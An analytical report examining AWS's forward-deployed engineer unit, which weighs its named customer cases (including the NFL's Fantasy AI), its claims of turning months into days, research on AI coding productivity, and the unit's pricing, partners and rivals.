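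Cox was also unusually capable before any pod arrived. It had more than 500 data scientists, and in late summer 2025 it took a group of employees off their normal jobs for 30 days to build agents. They wrote detailed requirements, then used AI to build faster, which is close to the method AWS teaches. Several of their projects reached production. In the sponsored article *How Cox Automotive Leaders Used an AI Sprint to Accelerate Product Development*, McClure (2026) quotes a Cox director as saying the aim was to do this "using internal talent".

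Mitchell also said AWS had deployed FDEs at Cox, again without naming a project. Even excellent work there would be a poor guide to what a pod could do for an insurer with two engineers to spare.

### The NFL's Fantasy AI

In fantasy football, fans assemble teams of real players and score points based on how those players perform each week. Fantasy AI advises fans on whom to play, which unclaimed players to pick up, and how an injury affects their team. The NFL offers it only to NFL+ Premium subscribers.

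The people who built the NFL's fantasy AI product explained how they did it at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, in December 2025. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of their talk as *AWS re:Invent 2025 -NFL Fantasy AI*. Mike Band, who manages research for Next Gen Stats, the league's player-tracking group, said an AWS team approached the league in June 2025. The league had "no formal design, no requirements, just an idea", and the season was two months away. Fans could use the product eight weeks later.

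Both AWS speakers worked for the Innovation Center, which the NFL's launch notice also credits, and the work began about a year before AWS announced the FDE unit. Brantley, the league's chief information officer, said in Amazon's announcement that the NFL had "partnered with AWS FDE", using the new unit's name for the older team's work. That is fair, since AWS has merged the two, but it isn't evidence that the new unit has delivered anything. The engineers also used AI in a more limited way than AWS now promises. They used it to learn unfamiliar software and to write tests and routine code, and they warned the audience against leaving it to work alone.

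The first difficulty was the data. A "snap" is the start of a play, but the league's database has several statistics based on snaps, including counts, shares and ratios. The team asked the NFL's analysts which statistics they would use for which questions, and wrote a short dictionary for the agent. The dictionary served a similar purpose to the semantic layer that AWS now promises every customer, but it was much simpler because the team had only eight weeks.

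The agent could also reach a good answer inefficiently. When somebody asked during testing for the best wide receiver to pick up for week 10, it used 1.3 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and customers pay for. It had been told to be thorough, so it fetched data on every receiver in the league, when a fan would consider perhaps ten. The team found this only because it had started logging each step the agent took. It then limited how much data the agent could request.

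| Problem | What the team did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Long descriptions of the data | Gave the agent only the relevant part of the dictionary | 70% fewer tokens at the start |
| Too many narrow tools | Combined them into fewer, broader ones | Tool descriptions half as long |
| The main model reaching its capacity limit | Switched to a second model automatically | 90% fewer capacity errors on launch day |
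| Fetching the same data for follow-up questions | Kept the two most recent large results in memory | Twice the throughput, 45% lower cost |

These engineering results are useful and more detailed than anything AWS has published about its other FDE customers. There is less evidence about the quality of the advice. The league's fantasy expert agreed with about 90% of the answers, meaning that they passed what Band called "the smell test". In the first month, fans asked 10,000 questions and the league recorded no incidents.

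If fans asked the same kinds of questions as the testers, the expert would have disagreed with about 1,000 of those answers. An "incident" must therefore mean something worse than bad advice, such as helping a fan place a bet, which the league had worked to prevent. The first version also had no feature for collecting feedback, so fans had to find another way to complain. 10,000 questions a month is only about 330 a day, which is small for a league with millions of fans, even if only paying subscribers can ask.

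Nobody reported whether fans who took the advice won more often. The league could easily check, because every player the assistant recommends gets a score that week.

The team left out several other features to meet the deadline, including conversation history and personal preferences. It also seems to have left out connections to fans' own fantasy leagues (the transcript says "leaks"). If so, fans had to tell the assistant who was on their team.

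The league's analysts also use the assistant to draft short notes for broadcasters. Band compared its note on one running back with a note a human analyst had written separately, and most of the facts matched. He said the team's output would go from "one times to now ten times", which sounds more like a goal than a measurement. Band still wants people to write the notes, because the assistant might not know, for example, that a team had just fired its defensive coordinator.

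### NFL IQ

The NFL launched NFL IQ on 2 March 2026 (NFL, 2026), four months before AWS announced the FDE unit. It is a separate section of the league's website for the months between seasons, when teams sign players and prepare for the draft, where they take turns choosing college players. Fans can look up which positions each of the 32 teams needs to fill, how much it can spend and which draft picks it holds.

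Ministry of Sport reported that a chat feature called Ask NFL IQ lets fans ask questions about the data without knowing how the database works. A fan can ask whom a team will draft, and then who would be the next best fit if another team takes that player first. AWS's *How NFL Next Gen Stats Built the NFL IQ AI Assistant* explains that the development team added data sources one at a time to check whether each one improved the answers.

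The NFL says its own Next Gen Stats group built NFL IQ using Amazon Quick, AWS's software for business dashboards. Ari Entin, who works in sports marketing at AWS, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that AWS built it with that group. Brantley's statement is the only one that mentions AWS FDE, and "just weeks" is the only indication of how long the work took.

The builders had already launched Combine IQ, a dashboard about the physical tests that college players take before the draft, in 2025 after six weeks of development, according to AWS. A sister product, Draft IQ, followed. AWS News Feed (2025) reports over 288,000 visitors for Combine IQ and over 853,000 for Draft IQ. The league hasn't published a comparable figure for NFL IQ. Brantley said that engagement with the two new products "was measurable from day one", but he didn't give a figure.

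### Southwest Airlines

On 17 June 2026, less than two weeks before the FDE launch, Southwest chose AWS as its preferred cloud provider. According to Amazon (2026), the airline plans to move its systems to the cloud by 2028. More than 2,700 of its developers use Kiro, AWS's coding agent, and their work includes modernising the old code behind Southwest's website. The airline is also adopting AI-DLC, the method that pods use.

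A pod may well have helped with some of this, but neither company has said so. The results are also vague. The airline says it can automate tasks "in minutes that used to take hours" but doesn't say which tasks. The 2,700 figure is the number of people who have the tool, and doesn't measure how much faster they work.

Southwest has publicly praised forward-deployed engineers from Salesforce, not AWS. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, placed its own engineers with the airline. A Southwest employee said they solved problems quickly and kept the airline's staff involved.

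### BMW, Jabil and Lyft

Amazon's announcement also mentions BMW, Jabil and Lyft, and credits the work for all three to the Innovation Center. Amazon says the centre helped BMW reduce service disruptions across a fleet of 23 million connected vehicles, but doesn't say by how much. Jabil, which manufactures products for other companies, got an assistant for its factory floor, and Amazon doesn't report any results from it.

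Lyft's 87% faster driver support is the only measured outcome of the three. The figure is hard to interpret without the original time, since it could mean a drop from ten hours to 78 minutes or from ten minutes to 78 seconds.

Amazon treats projects such as Lyft's support system as the centre's past work and the NFL's products as the work of the new unit, AWS FDE. But the centre also built Fantasy AI, one of the NFL's products. Amazon should therefore either count Lyft's support system as a result of AWS FDE too, or exclude Fantasy AI, which would leave AWS FDE with one fewer result than Amazon implies.

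The centre's overall record is fairly good by AWS's own count. Kell reports that more than 65% of the centre's projects in 2025 went into production. Its director, Sri Elaprolu, defines "production" as a live system that brings the customer real value. AWS hasn't published the list of projects, so outsiders can't check how strictly it applied that definition. The web-hosting company GoDaddy, which had worked with the centre for two years, had a sales-forecasting project in production. It was still piloting an AI feature for its domain-name search because a mistake there could cost it revenue.

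### Has AWS named anyone since?

AWS doesn't appear to have named a new FDE customer or published new results between July and early December 2026. Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner business, told Haranas in October that there was "absolutely more demand than supply" for this kind of work. That demand is a good sign for sales, but it doesn't show that the finished systems work.

Stevens's article on Simoneau's re:Invent 2026 interview doesn't name any customer of the physical AI team. AWS launched its FDE Competency at the same conference. Partners must show proven customer engagements to earn it, but Haranas names only World Wide Technology, which was planning to apply. BBVA and 3M have reported gains from AWS Context, but AWS hasn't said that a pod worked at either company.

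More than five months passed between the launch and early December, long enough for three 45-day engagements in a row. Some customers, particularly banks and government agencies, won't want publicity, and others may be waiting for a few months of results. But AWS can publish quickly when it has a good story. The talk about Fantasy AI took place about three months after the product reached fans.

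## Does the method turn months into days?

AWS hasn't shown that the method turns months into days for a whole deployment. AI agents can shorten some coding tasks from months to days, but in November 2026 AWS expected its engagements to take 45 to 90 days to reach production, Chen told Haranas. That would still be quick for a large company.

### When does the clock start?

Amazon promised days in place of months but didn't say when the count starts or ends. In two job advertisements on abilityLinks, AWS promises weeks rather than days. One asks for engineers to build platforms that cut the wait for a useful result "from months to weeks". The other, for a security manager, describes the unit's speed as "weeks, not quarters".

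| Who gave the figure | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, June 2026 | Days | Not stated | A "deployment" |
| The NFL, June 2026 | "Just weeks" (eight for Fantasy AI) | For Fantasy AI, when AWS approached the league | Launch to fans |
| Marketing Edge, August 2026 | 45 days | After a feasibility check | Production |
| Chen, November 2026 | 45 to 90 days | Not stated | Production |

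Suppose the invented insurer spends three months choosing a cloud provider and a model, then two weeks on the feasibility check, and the pod launches the claims agent 45 days later. AWS could truthfully report 45 days, while the insurer's managers would count about 150. The end date is also ambiguous, because an agent is in production whether it handles 5% of claims or all of them, and getting from one to the other may take months.

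The 45-day figure is also older than the unit. About a year before the launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that customers of the Generative AI Innovation Center could launch systems "in as little as 45 days". According to Kell, the centre's projects could reach production in six to eight weeks (42 to 56 days) when it opened in 2023. AWS (2025) reported that Jabil deployed its factory assistant, one of the centre's projects, in three weeks.

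So the headline time has barely changed in three years, even though the models have become much better. The projects have probably become harder, because an agent that pays claims needs more permissions and more testing than a chatbot that explains them. Still, the 45 days aren't evidence that AWS's agent-first method made deployments faster.

Finishing a single feature in days is realistic. In *DEV Track Spotlight*, Grosch describes how James Hood, an AWS engineer, added a feature to one of the company's coding tools, in a codebase he had never seen and a programming language he didn't know. He finished the change after two days, but even inside AWS it took until day seven to reach users.

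### The Bedrock rebuild

AWS's best-known example of speed is the rebuild of Bedrock's inference engine. It took six engineers 76 days, or about 15 person-months. The estimate was 30 developers for 12 to 18 months, or 360 to 540 person-months, which gives the 24- to 36-fold saving in labour. Calendar time fell only about five- to sevenfold, because the planned team was five times as large.

A customer waiting for a system cares about calendar time. If a deployment used to take six months and a pod matched the Bedrock team's gain, the customer would wait 25 to 38 days. Cutting the wait to six days would require a thirtyfold gain.

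The comparison depends on a guess about how many people and how much time the work would usually need. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders that such a job might normally take 40 people about a year. ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building* reports that Alison Kay, who runs AWS in the UK and Ireland, gave the same estimate.

Barr (2026), a vice president at AWS, gives another version in *Building a GenAI-Driven Developer Organization*. In Barr's account, the team planned to spend a year getting to launch and another matching the old engine's features. After a month, it realised this was too slow and that it had to either add more than 30 people or find another way. It went ahead with 11 people, not six. Adding 30 people to those 11 would make about 40, which may explain why there are two estimates.

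With 11 people, the project took 27.5 person-months, and the labour saving falls to between 13 and 20 times. The 76 days also may not include that first month. If they don't, the work took about three and a half months, and the speedup over a planned year is closer to threefold.

The estimate may also have covered more work than was done in the 76 days. According to Liguori, it included moving customers and models to the new engine, whereas the 76 days produced the engine itself. If that migration made up a third of the 540 person-months, the estimate for the engine alone would be 360. The estimate could also be too low, since large software projects often overrun and thirty developers might have needed two years.

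The team was also far from typical. Liguori says the six included two distinguished engineers, who hold one of Amazon's top technical ranks, and some of the company's strongest experts in the field. Jassy says they were excited about starting over. Because they were building something new, they had no old code to work around. Such a team might have comfortably beaten the estimate without agents, and AWS can't put two distinguished engineers in every pod.

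The evidence for AWS's more dramatic figures for the project is weaker. AWS reports that individual productivity rose about twentyfold, from 2 commits (saved changes to the code) a week to 40, and that the team shipped more code in five months than in the previous ten years. In Barr's slides, both figures describe one senior principal engineer's experience, so somebody at AWS seems to have attributed one person's results to the team.

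Barr also reports that the number of bugs per line of code stayed the same. A team that writes 20 times as much code can therefore expect 20 times as many bugs, unless it also tests much more.

### Where the 4.5 comes from

The "median gains of 4.5x" that AWS cites on its website come from Amazon Stores, the retail side of the company, which followed about 50 ordinary teams for most of a year. These teams had the usual mix of junior and senior engineers and worked on existing code. The website mentions the figure in the same sentence as the Bedrock rebuild, which wrongly suggests that both describe the same work.

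Amazon counted the features each team deployed per sprint and divided that by the team's past rate. A team that went from two features per sprint to nine would score 4.5. This is a better measure than commits, because a feature has to reach customers before it counts. But a team can raise its score by splitting one feature into two, and the score doesn't measure whether anybody wanted the extra features.

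Liguori's account of the results is less favorable than the website's. Half the teams improved less than threefold, and the median improvement among the other half was 4.5-fold. The median for all the teams was therefore around threefold, and only about a quarter reached 4.5-fold.

AWS attributes the better results to teams changing how they worked as well as which tools they used. That's plausible, but AWS doesn't report assigning teams to the new practices at random. If Amazon ranked the teams first and then looked for habits the top teams shared, the top half would have had the higher median whatever the cause. A threefold gain across ordinary teams would still be remarkable.

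The ten-day sprint at Prime Video suggests that not all of the speedup comes from AI. The team there cut its estimate for a project from 90 weeks to 24, though both figures are forecasts. It attributed the gain to three factors that each made the work 1.5 times faster, or about 3.4 times faster combined. One was uninterrupted concentration, since the engineers had few meetings and no on-call duties. Without it, the combined speedup would be 2.25 times.

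### What researchers outside AWS have found

The best-known trial in this field found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, but it is now dated because it tested tools from early 2025. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

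METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 25% speed-up for the developer who gained most.

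METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the real gains are probably larger, because the trial missed the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Company records avoid this problem, though they have others. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. These engineers already had AI assistants in their code editors, so the 24% is the extra gain from agents. (The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

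*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. It examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers over 28 months. Ten months after the order, the average developer's monthly pull requests had risen 2.09-fold, from 21 to 44.

The researchers then compared each developer with their own past and with colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once, so it may or may not be due to AI. The conditions were close to a best case because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools.

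Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. A pod working on an insurer's claims database is likely to be dealing with old code. The company also kept up with the increase in changes partly by reviewing a smaller share of them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that is a crude measure of quality.

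Other data are less reassuring about quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, covers a panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams tracked by the analytics firm Faros AI. It reports that by May 2026 individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

Developers report larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI to build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive but unnecessary dashboard. METR could check the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

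Very large gains do happen on some days. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they completed work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved.

Most of these studies suggest that AI raised developers' output by between 25% and 100%. AWS's threefold median could still be right, because its teams had reorganised their work and AWS measured something different. A pod resembles AWS's teams more than it resembles the average engineer at Microsoft. The studies also stop in the first half of 2026, and models have improved a lot since. A tenfold gain in coding is therefore an optimistic but not absurd assumption for a pod.

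### What a tenfold gain in coding would do

*Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month study of Claude Code at Siemens. About 89% of survey responses reported a moderate or significant efficiency gain from the tool, but the participants were volunteers and only about one in seven answered a typical survey. Code-related tasks took up 30–40% of the time on their projects.

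The overall speedup follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that Barr also applies to software teams. If coding takes a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *s* at 10, that is 1.37 times as fast if *p* is 0.3 and 1.56 times if *p* is 0.4. Even if the agents wrote all the code instantly, the project would be only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast.

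Suppose the insurer's claims agent would take 120 working days the old way, with each part starting when the last one ends.

| Part of the deployment | Old way | Coding 10 times faster | Other parts halved too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and testing | 40 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Getting access to data | 25 days | 25 days | 12.5 days |
| Security review | 20 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| Business approvals | 20 days | 20 days | 10 days |
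| Staff training | 15 days | 15 days | 7.5 days |
| Total | 120 days | 84 days | 44 days |

Coding ten times faster saves 36 days and makes the whole deployment 1.4 times faster. Halving the time spent on everything else, with coding at the old speed, would save 40 days. So a pod that used no agents but got the insurer's departments to respond twice as fast would finish four days sooner than a pod that only sped up the coding.

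In practice, some of these parts overlap, which can make the gain from faster coding even smaller. If the insurer trained its staff during the 40 days of coding, the training added nothing to the schedule and the old total was 105 days. Once coding takes four days, the training takes longer than the coding, so the total falls only to 80 days, which is 1.3 times faster.

With both improvements, the deployment takes 44 working days, or about two calendar months, which is within Chen's range of 45 to 90 days. To finish in 12 working days, a tenfold gain overall, the insurer would have to fit data access, security review, approvals and training into eight days in total.

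### AWS's answer

Mitchell said at the launch that coding is only part of the problem. AWS places engineers beside the customer's business and security staff to speed up the other parts too. It wants its own security engineers to work with the pods from the start, so that security doesn't slow delivery. If the insurer's security team helps set the agent's permissions in week one, it should have far fewer objections in week six.

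The Innovation Center started each project with a workshop of several hours for the customer's data staff, business leaders and technologists. Its director told Kell that in some companies these groups had not yet all met to discuss the project. Bringing them together might save weeks of emails without any help from AI.

Amazon had the same problem at Prime Video, where agents produced more changes than people could review and the rules for data access assumed that a human was asking. Grosch reports that the company built agents to help with review, worked with its security and privacy staff to automate some of the rules, and got reviews back up to speed. But Grosch gives no figures, and a pod can't change an insurer's rules the way Amazon could change its own.

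Liguori's figures show how much delay remained even inside Amazon. Work that used to take 9 to 12 months to build now takes 1 or 2, but a company may still spend 2 months deciding to build it and 2 more approving the launch. The whole process then takes 5 or 6 months instead of 13 to 16, so the customer gets the product about 2.6 times sooner, even though building is six to nine times faster.

Short waits matter more as building time shrinks. Sivasubramanian says in *How agentic AI is rewiring Amazon’s teams and upending its traditions* that if he takes four or five days to approve something, he can add 10% to a team's schedule. The same wait would add about 10% to a 45-day engagement. If the insurer's risk committee meets on the first Tuesday of the month and the pod finishes its tests the next day, the launch slips by at least four weeks, because AWS's engineers can prepare the committee's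 papers but can't make it meet sooner.

### What evidence would settle it?

AWS could answer much of the question with records it presumably keeps. Vasquez called speed the "currency" that customers talk about, according to Quartz (2026), so AWS has good reason to measure it. For every engagement, including those it abandoned, AWS could publish when the customer first asked for help, when the pod got access to live data, when the system was first put to real use, and when it took over the full workload. Customers could then see the typical wait, the longest waits, and how long each stage took.

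Those dates still wouldn't show how long the customer would have taken without a pod. To find out, AWS could draw lots to decide which customers get a pod first, then compare them with those who carry on alone for the next six months. Borno says demand for this work exceeds supply, so some customers have to wait anyway. AWS would have to choose each customer's project and define "production" before the draw, so that nobody could switch to an easier project or a looser definition later.

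A lottery like this wouldn't need many customers. A change from months to days would probably be obvious with ten in each group, although a 10% improvement would be hard to detect among companies as different as a football league and an airline. A pod can launch sooner by testing less, so AWS should also check six months later whether the systems still work and how much their owners have had to repair.

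## Who pays, who supplies the engineers, and how do rivals' designs differ?

AWS funds the unit with Amazon's own money and charges customers for results instead of hours. It can recover its costs when those customers use more of its cloud. It started with its own engineers and increasingly relies on partners for more. Its rivals offer similar engineers but differ in what they hope customers will keep buying afterwards.

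### What the $1 billion buys

According to Constellation Research, the money covers growth in the engineering teams, market development funds, investments in cash and credits, and allocations for partners. Market development funds normally help partners pay for marketing, and credits are vouchers for AWS services. A credit costs AWS less than its face value because AWS charges more for computing than it spends to supply it. Chen told Haranas that the billion also pays for work that partners deliver, alone or jointly with AWS, so a good part of it may not go toward AWS engineers' salaries.

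AWS hasn't published the split or said how many years the money has to last. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, calls it an initial commitment, so AWS may add more. It can afford to, since $1 billion is about two days' sales at its third-quarter 2026 rate of $46 billion a quarter.

The $1 billion wouldn't fund a very large workforce for long, though. Suppose an engineer costs AWS $300,000 a year, including benefits and travel. A thousand engineers would cost $300 million a year, and the money would last a little over three years with nothing left for partners. Three thousand engineers would use it up in 13 months. But Quartz reports that AWS is filling some of the jobs with existing employees. AWS may not count their salaries toward the $1 billion.

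### Paying for results

Constellation Research describes the pricing as both fixed and based on outcomes, which can be different arrangements. A fixed price stays the same however long the work takes, while outcome-based pricing makes some of the payment depend on whether the customer's business improves.

Suppose six engineers each work eight hours a day for 32 working days at the invented insurer, and each engineer's time is worth £200 an hour. That comes to 1,536 hours and £307,200. The insurer wants to pay small claims within two days. The last column of the table shows a contract under which the insurer holds back half the fee until that happens.

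| What happens | Hourly billing | Fixed price | Half depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, goal met | £307,200 | £307,200 | £307,200 |
| 16 working days late, goal met | £460,800 | £307,200 | £307,200 |
| On time, goal missed | £307,200 | £307,200 | £153,600 |

A fixed price moves the risk of a delay to AWS, which would have to supply another 768 hours at no extra charge. The outcome-based contract also moves to AWS some of the risk that the agent works but doesn't help. Forrester considers this a real change from ordinary technology projects, where the supplier's job ends at launch and the customer has to find out whether anything improved.

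AWS hasn't published a standard contract, so we don't know how much of this risk it accepts. Amazon's phrase "shared goals and business results" would fit either of the last two columns. If the contract defines the result as "an agent in production", AWS gets paid even when claims take as long as before. If it defines the result as the time to pay a claim, the two companies have to agree on a starting figure and on what to do about a mild winter with few crashes. AWS would also reasonably want an exception for delays that the insurer causes, but a broad exception would return most of the risk to the insurer.

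Under any of these contracts, the insurer pays the cloud bill, assigns its own staff to the project for weeks, and may have to correct wrong payments.

### How AWS can earn the money back

*Forward-deployed Engineers*, from the technology research firm TBR, predicts that the work will be a loss leader, sold cheaply to encourage other purchases. A cloud provider can spread the cost of its engineers across cloud use, renewals and support contracts. It can also apply what the engineers learn to products for other customers.

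If each engineer costs $300,000 a year and a pod of six completes eight engagements a year, each engagement costs AWS $225,000. If AWS charged the insurer nothing and kept 30 cents of every extra dollar the insurer spent on its cloud, it would break even after $750,000 of extra spending, or $250,000 a year for three years. That is a lot for a small insurer but not for a bank. To break even on a unit of 1,000 engineers, AWS would need about $1 billion in extra sales for each year of their work, roughly 0.5% of its current annual sales rate of $184 billion. Because customers do pay something for the engagements, AWS would need less extra spending than these estimates suggest.

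These economics explain how AWS can afford to take risks on price. They also give it a reason to favour designs that use more of its services, which is a concern for customers in addition to the difficulty of leaving AWS later. The NFL's assistant once used 1.3 million tokens to answer a single question. AWS's engineers fixed the problem, but a customer without detailed logs might simply have paid the bill. The insurer's definition of success should therefore include a maximum running cost per claim.

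Customers with small cloud bills may not get a pod. TBR expects vendors to be selective about which accounts they subsidise, and thinks the model is hard to justify if every project remains a one-off. In that case AWS would have to keep paying for new connectors and ontologies that it couldn't reuse.

Partners usually can't recover their costs this way because they don't own the cloud, so they have to charge for the work more directly. AWS's credits and cash could make up some of the difference. From 2027, AWS will also base its partner incentives on the AWS revenue that each partner measurably brings in, Chen told Haranas. The insurer's partner may then also gain when the insurer's cloud bill goes up.

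### Hundreds of engineers, or thousands?

Most accounts, including those in Quartz and Channel Dive, put the workforce in the thousands, and Amazon has written of "thousands of AWS AI engineers". But Constellation Research reported that the unit would start with hundreds. AWS may have started with hundreds and planned for thousands, since it said at the launch that it would hire people and transfer others internally. The higher figure could also include staff who support the pods without belonging to one. AWS hasn't given an exact number for the launch or for now.

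A thousand engineers in pods of five or six make about 180 pods. If each pod completed eight 45-day engagements a year, with no holidays or waiting for customers, together they would complete about 1,450. The last column below more realistically assumes that each engagement takes 90 days, the long end of AWS's range, and that pods spend three quarters of their time on customers' projects.

| Engineers | Pods | 45-day engagements a year, full use | 90-day engagements a year, 75% use |
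|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 55 | 440 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 1,450 | 550 |
| 3,000 | 545 | 4,360 | 1,640 |

The estimate varies tenfold with the number of engineers and almost threefold with the assumptions about their time. Even 160 engagements a year would be a respectable business and far more than the six customers AWS has named, though customers who stay for several projects would account for many of those engagements.

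None of these figures is large for a company with AWS's reach, which explains why it wants help from partners. It has more than 140,000 of them, according to Haranas. If 1% supplied one pod each, that would make 1,400 pods, several times as many as AWS could form from 1,000 engineers.

### How partners got their own pods

In June, AWS wanted partners mainly as contributors. Vasquez told Channel Dive that most customers already had a partner and would want a pod that mixed the partner's staff with AWS's. Caylent, Slalom and Quantiphi, which had worked with the Generative AI Innovation Center, had already joined. Vasquez could "envision" customers asking for a partner to lead the work, but said, "I don't think we're fully there yet."

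Within weeks, in July, AWS launched a partner-led version of the programme, in which selected consulting firms build their own teams of engineers with AWS credentials. Pinapala promised that these teams would deliver working systems "in days, not months", as AWS had promised for its own pods.

Rashid explained in August that AWS brings software engineers and scientists, while partners bring "existing relationships, industry depth and operational reach", CRN reported. This division of labour is sensible because a partner that has worked for insurers for ten years may already know that cover depends on the date of the accident, which an AWS pod would have to learn from the claims manager.

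In October, AWS opened its three training pathways, Ground, Orchestrate and Prove, to partners. Each pathway offers individual engineers two levels of credential, FDE Validated and FDE Advanced. AWS later added the FDE Competency, for whole firms, at re:Invent.

To earn the Competency, a firm must be in one of the two higher partner tiers, Advanced or Premier, and already hold AWS's AI and data competencies. It must also show a dedicated FDE practice with credentialed engineers, finished work for AWS customers, a repeatable delivery method, and the reusable harness that Chen described. Bushman of World Wide Technology expects the Competency to bring his firm funding and introductions to AWS's customers.

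AWS's partners are expanding their FDE teams quickly. Caylent's chief executive, Val Henderson, says in *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026) that the company has about 125 FDEs and plans to retrain another 200 of its architects and engineers. That would bring its total to about 325, which could match the number AWS started with if AWS's "hundreds" meant about three hundred. Another partner, Intuitive.AI, says it placed about 42 FDEs on projects for very large companies in one month, with AWS sharing the investment.

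### Will the partners be any good?

Ray Wang's complaint about "fake FDEs", sales staff with a new title, applies most obviously to this kind of growth. When a firm places 42 FDEs in a month, most of them were probably doing similar work under another title. They may still be good at the job, since TBR thinks FDEs are in many respects the same as the cloud architects and consultants that vendors have sent to customers for years. But the insurer can't tell from the title alone whether an engineer can build a claims agent.

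To earn AWS's credentials, engineers take practical tests in environments that AWS sets up. AWS says it holds Competency partners to the same standard as its own teams. Henderson accepts that the easy option is to "slap an FDE title on this person", but says Caylent looks at engineering skill, fluency with AI and understanding of the customer.

Practical tests are much better than exams for checking whether somebody can build an agent that recovers from a failure, but they check the rest of the job less well. An environment that AWS has prepared won't include a database whose documentation is years out of date, or two departments that disagree about what an active customer is. The Competency's requirement for finished projects should cover some of this, depending on how closely AWS examines the projects. AWS has automated the review with agents, which Chen says cuts the processing time by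 70%, but it hasn't said how often the agents reject an application or whether a person talks to the customers.

A badge that is too easy to earn would mislead a lot of buyers. AWS's own research found that 87% of customers consider these competencies when choosing a partner, according to CRN's *AWS Launches ‘Important’ Agentic AI Competency To Elevate Partners* (2025). AWS has a reason to approve firms quickly, since Borno says demand exceeds supply and each new partner can bring it more cloud revenue.

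Wang's standard is that an FDE's work should feed back into the vendor's product. A partner's engineers may not meet it, however skilled they are. An AWS engineer who finds a fault in AgentCore may be able to get the AgentCore team to fix it, or even help with the fix. A partner's engineer can add a workaround to the partner's harness and report the problem to AWS. This difference matters to the insurer only if the project runs into the limits of AWS's software.

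Partners may do better in other respects. TBR thinks they are better placed to help with changes to jobs, approvals and workflows, and they can recommend another vendor's technology without harming their own sales. They are less neutral if AWS funds the project and pays them according to cloud revenue.

Caylent's work for Smarsh, which sells compliance software to financial firms, is at least some evidence that a partner can do this well. Caylent's FDEs brought Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into Smarsh's whole software process. Caylent reports that the share of defects that escaped testing fell by 40%, and that the project freed as much as $10 million worth of engineers' and product staff's time in its first year. That time is a saving only if people use it for something valuable. Smarsh is also a software company with a clear budget and plan, which makes it an easier place to start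 than an insurer's claims department.

Before it signs, the insurer could ask which engineers will actually come and what each has put into production. It could also ask for the phone number of a customer whose pod left six months ago.

### How the rivals compare

The table shows where AWS and its main rivals stood in mid-2026.

| Company or unit | Ownership and funding | People | What the customer keeps buying |
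|---|---|---|---|
| AWS FDE | Amazon; $1 billion | Hundreds or thousands, in pods of five or six | AWS's cloud |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI controls it, with 19 outside backers; $4 billion | Hundreds of FDEs | OpenAI's models |
| Ode with Anthropic | Joint venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and others; $1.5 billion | About 160 engineers | Anthropic's Claude models |
| Google Cloud | Google; $750 million programme that includes partners | Google's FDEs and partners' staff | Gemini and Google's cloud |
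| Microsoft Frontier Company | Microsoft; $2.5 billion | 6,000 industry and engineering experts | Microsoft's cloud and software |
| Palantir | Palantir; part of its normal business | FDEs on most large projects | Palantir's platform |
| Salesforce | Salesforce; funding not disclosed | 1,000 specialists promised | Agentforce, its software for agents |

The dollar amounts aren't comparable. Microsoft's $2.5 billion works out at about $417,000 per person, while Ode's $1.5 billion works out at about $9.4 million per engineer, roughly 22 times as much. Microsoft presumably already employed many of its 6,000 people, whereas the two ventures also need money to grow and to buy other firms. Quartz gives the $4 billion and $1.5 billion as valuations, but Forrester and others describe them as money invested.

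**OpenAI** has bought much of its workforce. Its Deployment Company began in May with the purchase of Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 specialists, and then bought Northslope, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*. Its engineers can stay far longer than a pod. OpenAI's existing FDE programme works with a company for months or years in teams of one to five engineers, according to 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese-language article relaying Wall Street Journal reporting.

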